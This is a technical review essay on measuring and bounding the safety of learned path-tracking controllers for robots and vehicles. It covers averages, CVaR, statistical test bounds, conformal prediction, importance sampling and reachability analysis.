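The worst case is a policy whose violations all come at the last step, where they have the least weight. For 500 steps and γ = 0.99, κ is about 30, so a nominal risk of 1% could be a real risk of 30%. The designer can compensate by setting a limit 30 times stricter, but this makes the policy more cautious. The researchers still used discounting in their experiments because it gave better results in practice.

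### The average depends on the path

Even an accurately measured average describes only the paths used to measure it. A robot might follow straight sections perfectly but average 0.6 m of error over the 4 m around each corner, with a peak of 1.2 m. Its mean error would be 0.24 m on a path with a corner every 10 m and 0.024 m on a path with a corner every 100 m, but on both paths it would exceed its 1 m error limit at every corner.

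The choice of track can also change which controller looks best. Sabaa and Emam compared their learned policy with three conventional controllers. Model predictive control repeatedly computes the best commands for the next five seconds. State feedback steers in proportion to the errors and the current steering angle. The Stanley controller, a geometric rule, combines heading error with a correction for distance from the path. The table gives their root mean square errors in metres.

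| Controller | S-curve | Lane change | Chicane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 0.314 | 0.197 | 0.189 |
| Model predictive control | 0.474 | 0.112 | 0.135 |
| State feedback | 1.155 | 0.198 | 0.451 |
| Stanley | 1.666 | 0.124 | 0.141 |

The learned policy came first on the S-curve, where it had trained, but third on the other two tracks. The Stanley controller came last on the S-curve and second on the other two. On 30 random tracks, Sabaa and Emam found that the Stanley controller had a lower average error than state feedback (0.304 m against 0.375 m), but it was the only one of the four controllers to leave the 4.9 m corridor, which it did on one track.

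Sharp turns often produce the largest errors. *Partial Motion Imitation for Learning Cart Pushing with Legged Manipulators* (2026) reports mean errors of 0.124 m on one path and 0.011 m on another for a legged robot pushing a shopping cart. Apart from the initial offset, the deviations came mostly at sharp turns, possibly because these required the robot to turn faster than it had in training. A sudden change of curvature has a similar effect, since no vehicle can change its steering angle instantly. In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026) used a learned policy to drive a 23-tonne loader along three paths, and the largest deviation, 1.91 m, was caused by such a change.

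The measured error also depends on which part of the vehicle is tracked. For highway tests of a truck, *Scalable High-Speed Lateral Control for Single-Body and Articulated Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a root mean square error of 0.30 m at the trailer's rear axle, with peaks of up to about 1.2 m. When the tractor drove the same route without its trailer, the root mean square errors at its two axles were 0.06 m and 0.08 m.

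### Small errors can build up

Averages of single-step errors, such as the mean difference between a policy's commands and those of the controller it learned from, are especially weak evidence of safety because in a closed loop each command affects the next state. Suppose a robot following a straight path at 1 m/s turns left by 0.01 radians (about half a degree) every second and never corrects it. Its heading error grows steadily and its cross-track error grows with the square of time, reaching 1 m after 14 seconds.

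A working policy corrects small errors as long as it responds properly in the states they lead to. If its response is slightly wrong, the errors can compound. If they grow by 5% per step, a deviation of 1 mm becomes 13 cm after 100 steps and 1.5 m after 150. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that a policy can pass a robustness check at every step and still violate a safety limit over a long run.

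*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that, for some systems, any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from an expert's recordings makes larger errors in operation than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This is true even of some systems in which disturbances die out by themselves and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. In a simulation of one such system, a policy that copied the expert drifted further and further off. Sending no commands at all gave larger errors at first, but they did not accumulate, and it eventually did better than every learned policy tested.

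The theorem covers offline reinforcement learning, the method used to train the delivery robot's policy. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed their systems to be difficult, so the theorem doesn't show that this robot is one of the bad cases. They also prove that plain imitation works well if the expert's recordings cover the possible states widely enough. Jäger and colleagues recorded three different controllers, which may have helped, but nobody has checked whether their recordings meet this condition.

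Mean cross-track error over complete drives is better evidence of safety than a one-step average because it includes any error that built up during those drives. However, it does not measure error that would build up only on a longer drive or from a different starting position.

### What averages are good for

Averages are still the right measure for anything that adds up over many trips, such as energy, travel time or tyre wear. Over 30 starting positions, Sabaa and Emam's car used an average of 19.4 kJ per run with the learned policy and 10.3 kJ with model predictive control. A fleet operator can multiply those figures by the number of runs to compare electricity bills, and a few unusually wasteful runs would hardly matter. Average error and average steering effort also help to compare comfort, since passengers feel constant small corrections throughout a ride. But good driving on the rest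 of a trip does not make up for a single large deviation.

### Conditional value at risk

Some researchers accept this criticism of the mean and use a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. The most common is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average over the worst share α of cases. If F⁻¹(u) is the value that a share u of cases do not exceed, then

CVaR_α = (1/α) × the integral of F⁻¹(u) from u = 1 − α to 1

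With 100 drives and α = 0.1, the conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the ten worst drives. If 90 drives have no violations and ten have a cost of 100 each, the mean cost is 10 but the CVaR is 100.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, used this measure on simulated robots that had to reach goals among hazards. They counted the violations in each drive of up to 1,000 steps, with a limit of 25. Policies from one standard algorithm, constrained policy optimization, averaged 19 violations per drive, which was within the limit, but their worst tenth of drives averaged 139. In a task where the robot had to push a box, another algorithm averaged 20 violations per drive overall and 204 in the worst tenth. The worst tenth can average at most ten times the overall mean, so practically all the violations in that task came from one drive in ten.

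Training directly against CVaR helped only in some tasks. Tetteh and Fleming brought the worst tenth of runs within budget for several simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit. In the navigation tasks, stronger penalties made the robots stop completing the task before the worst runs became safe. Tetteh and Fleming suspect that controlling the worst runs depends on how often a policy can produce runs that are both safe and successful, though their experiments don't establish the cause.

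CVaR still doesn't bound the maximum error, because it is an average over the worst cases and the largest of them can exceed that average. The robot that spends 2% of its time 2.55 m from the path has a CVaR of 0.55 m over the worst 10% of its time, which is below a 1 m limit. CVaR does limit how often violations happen. If the largest errors on the worst 1% of trips average no more than 1 m, then at most 1% of trips exceed 1 m. For a fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day, that allows up to ten violations a day.

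It also matters whether CVaR is calculated over whole trips or single moments. Wang, Cao and Hu (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to the cost of single time steps, and they note that this cannot distinguish isolated bad moments from clusters. Twelve separate seconds just over the edge of the sidewalk would count the same as twelve seconds in a row, even though the unbroken stretch gives a car far more time to hit the robot.

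A smaller α brings CVaR closer to the maximum but leaves less data, since the worst 1% of 500 trips is only five trips. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026), a paper on financial risk, handles this by fitting a curve from extreme value theory to the losses above a high threshold to estimate rarer ones. Applied to a delivery robot, the method would assume that the largest deviations follow the same pattern as the moderately large ones. That assumption could fail at a type of corner the robot has never met.

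## How much testing is needed to bound the risk of a large deviation?

Counting violations gives a bound that an average cannot. The engineer fixes a deviation limit, sends the robot on n independent test runs and counts the runs in which it exceeds the limit. If a run contains a violation with probability p, then all n runs are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this falls to 5%:

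p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

After 30 clean runs the bound is 9.5%, because a robot with a higher violation rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing 30 runs without a violation. The last column of the table shows how long the fully trained delivery robot would take to drive its 70 m square course that many times at its average speed of 0.73 m/s.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | Driving time |
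|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 48 minutes |
| 300 | 1.0% | 8 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3.3 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 33 days |

Even one violation in 10,000 trips may be too many, since a fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day would have one about every ten days. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, a 2025 paper, models a self-driving car that meets hazards at intersections. When the driving policy failed at a rate of 10⁻⁵ in every hazardous state, the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours of operation exceeded 3%. At a rate of 10⁻⁶, the probability was well below 1%, but according to the paper, such a low rate may be very hard to demonstrate. By the formula above, demonstrating it would take about three million trials without a failure.

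If k of n runs contain violations, the bound is the largest violation probability p for which k or fewer violations would still have at least a 5% chance. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) sets out this general form of the calculation. One violation in 30 runs raises the bound from 9.5% to 14.9%. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 despite one violation, the robot needs about 47,000 runs instead of 30,000.

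The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that they resemble the robot's later work. In a simulator without randomness, 30 runs from the same starting position are identical, so they count as one run. If all the runs use one track, the bound applies only to that track. A delivery trip ten times as long as a test run has roughly ten times as many chances for a violation.

### Choosing a checkpoint by its tests

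The bound holds for a checkpoint that the engineer chose before the tests. Suppose the engineer instead saves 20 checkpoints, tests each in 30 runs and keeps one that had no violations. If every checkpoint violates the limit in 5% of runs, each has a 21% chance of completing all 30 runs without a violation (0.95³⁰ = 0.215). The engineer then has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.785²⁰) of finding at least one such checkpoint, though it is no safer than the others.

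In this example the 9.5% bound happens to be true, since the real rate is 5%. But if all 20 checkpoints violated the limit in 10% of runs, there would still be a 58% chance that at least one showed no violations in testing, so the method would give a false bound 58% of the time. It should do so at most 5% of the time.

The remedy is to test the chosen checkpoint again in fresh runs and calculate the bound from those runs alone. A checkpoint with a 10% violation rate has only a 4% chance of passing 30 fresh runs. If the chosen checkpoint fails, the engineer can't simply give the next candidate the same test, because across all 20 candidates the chance that at least one such checkpoint passes is again 58%. The engineer can instead make the first tests strict enough to allow for 20 attempts. Each checkpoint then needs 60 clean runs to support the same 9.5% bound, which takes 1,200 runs in all,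 compared with 630 for the first tests and one fresh set.

He, Tian and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, where they retrain robot policies over several rounds. They report the lowest failure rates they observed and warn that this selection may make the rates optimistic. For a four-legged robot that they retrained on randomly collected data, the failure rate was lowest after the first of three rounds, at 3.57 per 10,000 runs, and was 3.89 per 10,000 after the third.

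### Conformal prediction

In conformal prediction, the engineer chooses a probability and uses test runs to find the corresponding distance. Suppose the robot makes 19 calibration runs and its largest deviation is 0.62 m. Then the next run will stay within 0.62 m with a probability of at least 95%. This is because each of the 20 runs, including the next one, is equally likely to have the largest deviation, so the next run exceeds all the others with a probability of at most 1 in 20.

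For n calibration runs and an accepted risk α, the engineer sorts the maximum deviations of the runs from smallest to largest and takes number

(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 runs and α = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest deviation, so a single extreme run does not determine it. Bounding the risk at 1 in 10,000 requires 9,999 runs. The method makes no assumption about how the deviations are distributed, but it does not limit how far the robot strays when it exceeds the bound.

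Nineteen runs are enough for a 95% conformal guarantee, while 19 clean runs give a binomial bound of only 14.6%, because the conformal guarantee is weaker. Its 95% is an average over all the sets of calibration runs that the engineer might have got. With an unlucky set, the largest of the 19 deviations is small and later runs often exceed it. The chance that more than 10% of later runs will exceed it is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. An operator who uses one calibrated bound for months needs a guarantee for that particular bound. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this stronger kind of guarantee, with one number for the accepted risk and another for the chance that an unlucky calibration set makes the true risk higher. With both at 5%, using the largest deviation as the bound requires at least 59 calibration runs, the same number as the binomial formula requires.

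The symmetry argument depends on exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the results stays the same when their order changes. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but successive time steps of a single run are not, because a robot that is 0.8 m from its path will still be close to 0.8 m from it a tenth of a second later. The calibration therefore has to use one number per run, such as the maximum deviation, and cannot treat each time step as a separate test.

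Changing the path also breaks exchangeability. If the fully trained delivery robot's 30 runs on the curved track were exchangeable with another run there, that run would stay within their maximum deviation of 0.227 m with probability 30/31, or about 97%. But the same policy deviated by 1.375 m on the square track.

Calibration data can also become unrepresentative when other people or vehicles react to the robot. For example, if an engineer uses the calibrated distance to make the robot keep more clearance from pedestrians, they may walk differently than they did in the calibration runs. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the policy depends on calibration data that change with the policy. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) looks for a safety margin that no longer shifts the behaviour from which it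 was calculated.

A retrained policy needs a new calibration for the same reason. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) reuses the old bound by adding an offset to it. The engineer must first establish how much further the new policy can deviate than the old one from the same starting position. If the difference is never more than 0.1 m, the engineer can add 0.1 m to the old bound.

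Engineers can also correct the bound for a change in conditions. One correction gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the new conditions. If sharp corners are three times as common in the new neighbourhood, runs with sharp corners get three times their original share of the weight. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such weights are hard to calculate in practice, especially when many variables describe each situation. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a simpler correction, which widens the bound to allow for any change up to a stated size. One measure of that size is the total variation distance, the most by which the probability of any event can differ between the old and new conditions. If this distance is at most 2%, a bound calibrated for 97% still holds with 95% probability, and the largest deviation from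 33 runs is enough to set it. This correction, too, requires the engineer to know a limit on how much conditions have changed.

### The scenario approach

Engineers often use test runs to design something, such as a safe region for the robot, and then want to know how often new runs will violate the design. Estimating this rate from the same runs makes the design look better than it is. The scenario approach corrects for this by counting the parameters that the engineer fitted to the runs.

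Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use this approach in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*. Suppose that an optimisation adjusts m parameters to N sampled runs and that k of these runs violate the resulting design. For problems of a suitable (convex) form, new runs violate it with a probability of at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, if

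C(k + m − 1, k) × the sum over i from 0 to k + m − 1 of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b items from a. The simplest design for a path tracker is a corridor just wide enough to contain all N runs. It has one parameter, its width, and no violations, so the condition reduces to the binomial bound again, (1 − ε)^N ≤ δ. Each further parameter increases the number of runs needed. With five parameters and no violations, a 1% bound at 95% confidence takes about 900 runs, compared with 300 for one parameter.

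Prashant and Easwaran use the method to decide where to train further. They first train a policy with PPO for 100,000 episodes, then sample 1,000 runs and fit two boundaries, one cautious and one generous, around the states from which the policy seems safe. The boundaries are linear functions of a compressed description of the state, which a neural network learns from images. States between the two boundaries are doubtful. They generate more states like these, find the starting positions that lead there, and train the policy from those positions for another 100,000 episodes. They then recalculate the bounds.

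For a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, this narrowed the range for the probability of a violation from 11–41% to 9–18%. The same amount of further training with ordinary PPO gave 20–45%. For a cart balancing a pole, the range went from 21–48% to 10–15%, compared with 21–43% for ordinary PPO. A method that trains against an adversary came close on both tasks, with 9–24% for Ant and 10–19% for the cart. This suggests that the choice of starting positions matters more than the number of extra episodes. However, even the lowest upper end of these ranges, 15%, is far too high for a robot on a sidewalk.

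The percentages also need some caution, because Prashant and Easwaran calculate them from a shorter formula that they derive from the theorem:

ε = (k + m − 1 + √(2(k + m − 1) ln(1/δ))) / N

With one parameter and no violations, this gives zero after any number of runs, even one. With two parameters, no violations, 1,000 runs and δ = 0.001, it gives 0.47%, while the theorem gives 0.92%. The published figures are therefore better read as estimates than guarantees. They also rest on Prashant and Easwaran's stated assumption that the sampled runs represent those in operation.

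### Searching for failures

Most random test runs are easy, so engineers learn little from them. Falsification is a deliberate search for a case in which the controller fails. It suits path tracking well because the maximum cross-track error measures how close a run came to failing, and the search can use near misses to find larger deviations.

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) used this kind of search in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* to test three neural networks that keep a simulated car in its lane. The networks had learned by imitating an automatic driver. Each test road is a list of segment lengths and angles. The search starts with random roads, has the car drive each one, and scores each road by the car's largest distance from the lane centre. It then swaps the ends of high-scoring roads, changes some angles or lengths, and repeats. Some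 failures are caused by the simulator rather than the controller. When Sorokin and colleagues searched in one simulator and reran the failures in others, only 47% recurred every time. Searching in two simulators at once raised this to 70%.

*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) lists several other search methods that researchers have used to choose tests for learned controllers. One trains a second policy as an adversary. The cross-entropy method repeatedly draws new tests from around the worst ones so far. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to past scores and uses it to pick the next test.

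A search can find failures that thousands of random runs miss. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulator, where a car cuts in ahead of the truck and random errors distort the truck's estimate of where the car is. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 random runs. Warner and colleagues then trained two search methods for 1,000 runs each and evaluated each on 300 more. In adaptive stress testing, an adversary learns to choose the errors, and 94.6% of its runs ended in a collision. The other method trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far, and it produced nine collisions in 300 runs. The adversary's collisions tended to follow one pattern, while the generative model's were more varied and involved much more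 likely errors. In four of the generative model's nine collisions, however, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the car.

These collisions are consistent with the 2,000 clean runs, which rule out only rates above 0.15%. The 94.6% figure doesn't measure the truck's risk on the road, because the adversary chose the errors. For the same reason, an adversarial search that finds no failures gives no upper bound on the risk. The 3/n formula applies only to runs drawn at random from operating conditions.

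### Learning from earlier checkpoints

If a test records only success or failure, a search for failures has no near misses to guide it. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) instead guides the search with failures logged earlier in training. An almost finished policy rarely fails, but it failed often at those earlier stages, and the log shows the conditions in which it did.

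They tested a simulated racing car, which fails when it hits a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which fails when it falls over. For each, they trained a second neural network on the training log to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. The starting condition was the shape of the track, described by 12 numbers, for the car and the initial pose for the humanoid. They left out data from the beginning of training, when the policies failed from almost any starting condition.

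To find a failure, the program draws 1,000 random tracks, or 10,000 random poses, and simulates only the one with the highest predicted probability of failure. If the policy doesn't fail, the program draws a new batch. The table gives the median over five trained policies for each task. The times exclude training the predictor, which took 5 minutes for the car and 70 for the humanoid.

| Task | Episodes to a failure, random tests | With predictor | Time, random tests | With predictor |
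|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,000 | 5 | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 77 hours | 6 minutes |

At a failure rate of one in 110,000 episodes, random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. This is more episodes than the humanoid's training took, which was fewer than 300,000.

Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, beginning with the most recent. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, far fewer than random tests needed. But for one of the five humanoid policies, none of the old failures happened again, and the method fell back on random tests. A policy can learn to handle the exact cases in which it once failed and still fail in similar ones.

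### Importance sampling

Targeted tests overstate the risk, because they contain too many difficult cases. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each result. If p(x) is the probability of starting condition x in operation and q(x) its probability in the tests, the estimated failure probability is

P = (1/n) × the sum over all test runs of C × p(x)/q(x)

where C is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

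Suppose 1% of a delivery robot's routes contain a very sharp corner, and the engineer uses such routes for half of 1,000 test runs. A failure on a sharp-corner route then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a failure on any other route has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the robot fails ten times, all on sharp-corner routes, the estimated failure probability is 10 × 0.02/1,000, or 2 in 10,000. In 1,000 random runs, the robot would meet only about ten sharp-corner routes and would most likely not fail.

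The estimate is correct on average for any q that can produce every starting condition in which the policy can fail, but a poor choice of q makes it vary widely from one set of tests to the next. For example, a single failure on an ordinary route would add 1.98/1,000 to the estimate above, making it 11 times as large.

Uesato and colleagues prove that, when chance also affects the outcome from a given start, the best q is proportional to p(x) times the square root of the true failure probability. A track on which the car is 100 times as likely to crash should therefore appear ten times as often in tests, relative to its share in operation. They use the predictor's output in place of the true probability. To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three with 95% probability, they needed 750 episodes for the car, compared with 11,000 with random tests, and 15,000 for the humanoid, compared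 with 510,000. These savings are much smaller than the savings in finding one failure, because an accurate estimate requires samples of every kind of failure.

Uneven weights also reduce how much each run adds to the precision of the estimate. He and colleagues used such weights on 50 trials of a real robot arm that picks up bananas, and the result was about as precise as one from 12 unweighted trials.

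An estimate is not yet an upper bound, and the binomial formula does not apply to weighted results. Dietrich and colleagues derive a formula that does. They first limit the weights by drawing a share α of the tests from the suspected failure region and the rest from normal operation, so no weight exceeds W = 1/(1 − α). Then, with confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

P + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

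where P is the weighted estimate, V is the sample variance of the weighted results and N is the number of runs. They tried it on a simulated quadrotor that has to stay within a range of heights, whose true failure rate was about 1.37%. After a million runs, at a confidence of 99.9999%, the weighted bound was 1.38% and the binomial bound from random tests 1.43%.

For very rare failures, however, this formula doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to show that a policy is safe enough. Its last term is at least 8.6/N at 95% confidence, no matter how well the tests are targeted. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would take more than 86,000 weighted runs, compared with 30,000 random runs without a failure. Weighted tests can still reveal in relatively few runs that a policy isn't safe enough.

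### Which checkpoint is the most reliable?

Uesato and colleagues also used importance sampling to choose among 50 checkpoints of the humanoid policy, taken at even intervals during training, excluding the earliest part. In random tests, 36 of the 50 had not failed once after 500,000 episodes, so those tests gave no basis for choosing among the 36. Importance sampling soon identified the weak checkpoints, and the checkpoint it selected ran on average more than three times as many episodes between failures as one picked at random from the 36.

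To check this, Uesato and colleagues ran each checkpoint through 160,000 random episodes, eight million in total, which took 231 days of processor time. Two checkpoints never failed. Reliability rose and fell during training, so more training did not always make the policy safer, and the last checkpoint was not among the reliable ones. Uesato and colleagues think the policy seldom encountered the remaining failures during training, so training did little to remove them. Choosing the final checkpoint, as many engineers would, was worse than choosing by weighted tests.

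### When a mature policy fails in new ways

The predictor learns mostly from immature policies, so it helps only if mature policies fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a simple case in which the failure probability is a product, g(x) × h(θ), where g(x) describes how difficult the starting condition x is and h(θ) describes how weak the policy is at stage θ of training. The predictor can then learn g from the failures of weak policies. An error in h does no harm because it changes all the predictions by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

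A path tracker might not behave like this. An immature policy may run wide at every sharp corner, while the mature policy takes corners well but weaves on long, gentle bends at full speed. Nearly all the tests chosen using the predictor would then be on sharp corners. A search would find no failures, and a weighted estimate would usually be too low, though a rare failure on a gentle bend would push it far too high. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest running random tests alongside the targeted ones and relying on the random tests if several of them fail. This at most doubles the number of tests.

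Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this assumption in *DreamTest*. For three policies, they ran the final version on most of the cases logged during training. One of the policies, trained with SAC, drives a simulated car from camera images and fails when the car leaves the road. Of 5,162 roads, the final policy succeeded on 227 where the car had failed in training, and failed on 291 where it had succeeded. The overall failure rates imply that about 44% of the final policy's failures happened on roads the car had driven safely in training. The share was about 57% for a simulated humanoid and about 30% for a car that parks itself. Some of these changes may be due to randomness in the policy or the simulator, but a list of failures from training is clearly an incomplete guide to the final policy's failures.

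Xu and colleagues make fuller use of the log by training a network on every recorded step to predict how the vehicle moves and how the policy responds. The network can then simulate a whole drive on a new road. It simulates drives on 3,000 roads, and only the 50 with the highest predicted risk are tested in the real simulator. For the camera-driven car, an average of 12.2 of the 50 roads produced new failures, compared with 6.8 for the best earlier method. However, the final policy failed on 12.8% of the logged roads, so 50 random roads would also include about six failures. The gain over random testing was much larger for the parking policy, which failed less often, in only 1.4% of cases. For that policy, the network combined with a search that starts from known failures found 14.5 new failures in 50 tests, while random testing found 0.5.

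## Can every possible deviation be computed in advance?

Reachability analysis covers a whole region of starting states at once, while tests cover only a finite number of them. The reachable set contains every state the closed loop can reach from that region. For a neural-network controller and a nonlinear vehicle, nobody can compute this set exactly in a reasonable time. Engineers therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the reachable set and usually other states too. If this larger set stays within 1 m of the path, so does every drive that the vehicle equations allow from that region.

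The computation has five steps:

1. Choose the starting states, for example all those with both errors within 0.1.
2. Bound the policy's output over all of these states.
3. Push the set through the vehicle equations for one time step, allowing every command within the bounds.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from the new set until the end of the chosen period, the horizon.
5. Check whether any part of any of the sets lies beyond the deviation limit.

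### A worked example

Suppose the delivery robot drives along a straight path at 1 m/s and receives ten commands a second. For small heading errors, its equations are roughly

d' = d + 0.1θ

θ' = θ + 0.1u

where d' and θ' are the errors one step later and u is the turn rate. To keep the arithmetic short, let the policy be the formula u = −d − 2θ instead of a network. Both errors start between −0.1 and 0.1, in metres and radians.

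Substituting the policy into the second equation gives θ' = 0.8θ − 0.1d. The largest possible heading error after one step is then 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.09. Repeating the calculation with the new ranges gives 0.083.

Now suppose the engineer bounds the command separately. Over the starting states, u lies between −0.3 and 0.3, so θ' could be as large as 0.1 + 0.03 = 0.13, and the bound after another step is 0.167. The bound grows because it allows for a robot heading 0.1 radians to the left and turning further left at 0.3 radians per second, but at a heading error of 0.1 the policy always turns the robot right, at between 0.1 and 0.3 radians per second.

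The table gives the resulting bounds on the cross-track error in metres and the largest error any drive can actually have at that step.

| Steps | True maximum | Command linked to state | Command bounded separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.123 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.143 | 0.188 |
| 20 | 0.066 | 0.272 | 3.80 |
| 50 | 0.006 | 0.918 | about 2,500 |

Every drive converges to the path and stays within 0.125 m of it. But when the command is bounded separately, the computed set of possible deviations crosses the 1 m limit after 14 steps and extends 2.5 km to either side of the path after five seconds.

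*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) calls the cause of this growth the dependency problem. The heading error appears twice in the calculation, once directly and once through u, and the method treats the two appearances as unrelated quantities.

Linking the command to the state removes that error, but the bound still grows because the method records only the range of each variable after each step. A robot that is 0.11 m from the path after one step must have a heading error of exactly 0.07. The recorded ranges form a box that also allows a heading error of 0.09 at that distance, so the next step's calculation includes an impossible state. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) describes how such errors compound in a closed loop, which engineers call the wrapping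 effect. In the example, the linked bound on d eventually grows by about 4% a step and crosses 1 m after 53 steps. Over-approximation therefore gets worse as the horizon lengthens, even when the real deviations shrink.

The remedy is to express each later state in terms of the starting state and compute the range only at the end. After two steps, d'' = 0.99d + 0.18θ, which gives the true maximum of 0.117 m. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) call this symbolic reachability in *Closing the Loop*. They call the box method concrete reachability. They use it by default because it takes less computation, and switch to the symbolic method when the boxes fail to prove safety.

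### Bounding a network's output

A neural network consists of many simple parts rather than a single formula like −d − 2θ. In many networks, each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, then outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If the range of z over a set of states lies entirely above or below zero, the unit's output is a linear function of z, which a tool can handle exactly.

If z can have either sign, the tool encloses the output between two straight lines. If z lies between −1 and 2, for example, the upper line rises from 0 at z = −1 to 2 at z = 2, so it is 0.67 too high at z = 0. The lower line passes through the origin with any slope from 0 to 1, and the tool can search for the slope that gives the tightest final result.

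Linear bound propagation combines these lines through all the layers. It produces two linear functions of the state that enclose the policy's output, such as

−d − 2θ − 0.05 ≤ u ≤ −d − 2θ + 0.05

These bounds preserve the command's dependence on the state. In the worked example, they would raise the heading bound after one step from 0.09 to 0.095, whereas bounding u separately would raise it to 0.13. CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, works backwards from the output, which usually gives tighter bounds than working forwards.

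Other methods propagate plain intervals, which is faster but gives looser bounds, or zonotopes, many-sided shapes that can tilt and so add less overestimation from wrapping. Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an interval for the remaining error, give even tighter bounds but take more computation.

Splitting the starting set also tightens the bound. If the engineer cuts the box in the example into four squares half as wide and follows each separately, the linked bound on d after 50 steps falls from 0.92 m to 0.46 m. Halving the width again lowers the bound to about 0.23 m but requires 16 squares. With 12 state variables, halving every range just once produces 4,096 boxes.

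Branch and bound saves computation by splitting only the pieces whose bounds are too loose to give an answer. It can also split on a unit in the network, treating positive and negative z separately, so that the unit is exactly linear in each case. In the worst case, the number of pieces still grows exponentially.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi method

Boxes and zonotopes fit some reachable sets badly. The Hamilton-Jacobi method can represent a set of almost any shape, because it computes a number for every state instead of following the set's edges. For a path tracker with a 1 m limit, this number is the smallest margin that the vehicle will have between now and the end of the horizon T:

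V(x, t) = the minimum of 1 − |d(s)| over all times s from t to T

where the vehicle is in state x at time t. If V is positive, the vehicle stays within the limit. In the worked example, with no limit on the turn rate, a robot that starts 0.9 m to the left of the path and heads 0.4 radians further left reaches 0.972 m before it returns, so V is 0.028. With a heading error of 0.6 radians it reaches 1.028 m, and V is −0.028.

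*Contract2Reach* (2026) defines the value function V for a vehicle that always receives the best possible commands, so a positive value means that some sequence of commands keeps the vehicle safe. To check whether a particular policy keeps it safe, Gupta and Hwang substitute that policy's commands for the best possible ones.

The computation runs backwards in time on a grid of states. At the end of the horizon, V is simply the current margin. One step earlier, the value at each grid point is either the margin there or the value at the state to which the vehicle moves next, whichever is smaller. In continuous time, this rule becomes the equation

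∂V/∂t + min(0, H) = 0

where H is the rate at which V changes as the vehicle moves.

Gupta and Hwang use the same equation to allow for errors in the vehicle model. They treat the error as an adversary that pushes the vehicle in the most harmful direction at every moment. If f is the modelled motion and the error in state variable i is at most eᵢ, then

H = ∇V · f − the sum over i of |∂V/∂xᵢ| × eᵢ

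The first term is the change in V the model predicts, and the second is the most the error can subtract from it. Gupta and Hwang set each eᵢ to three standard deviations of the model's prediction errors on data held out from training. Larger errors may still occur, so their result is only as reliable as this estimate of the error.

The analysis can run forward or backward in time. A forward reachable tube contains every state that the vehicle can reach from the starting set during the horizon. Gupta and Hwang used forward tubes to show that all nine of the policies discussed earlier were unsafe. A backward reachable tube contains every state from which the vehicle can reach a violation, where V is zero or less. An operator could still use an unsafe policy from any starting state outside this tube. For a simulated drone with three state variables, the backward tube ruled out some starting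 positions that were safe.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward analysis for neural-network controllers. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025), Xu, Serry and colleagues train a controller to steer through sets computed backwards along its planned trajectory.

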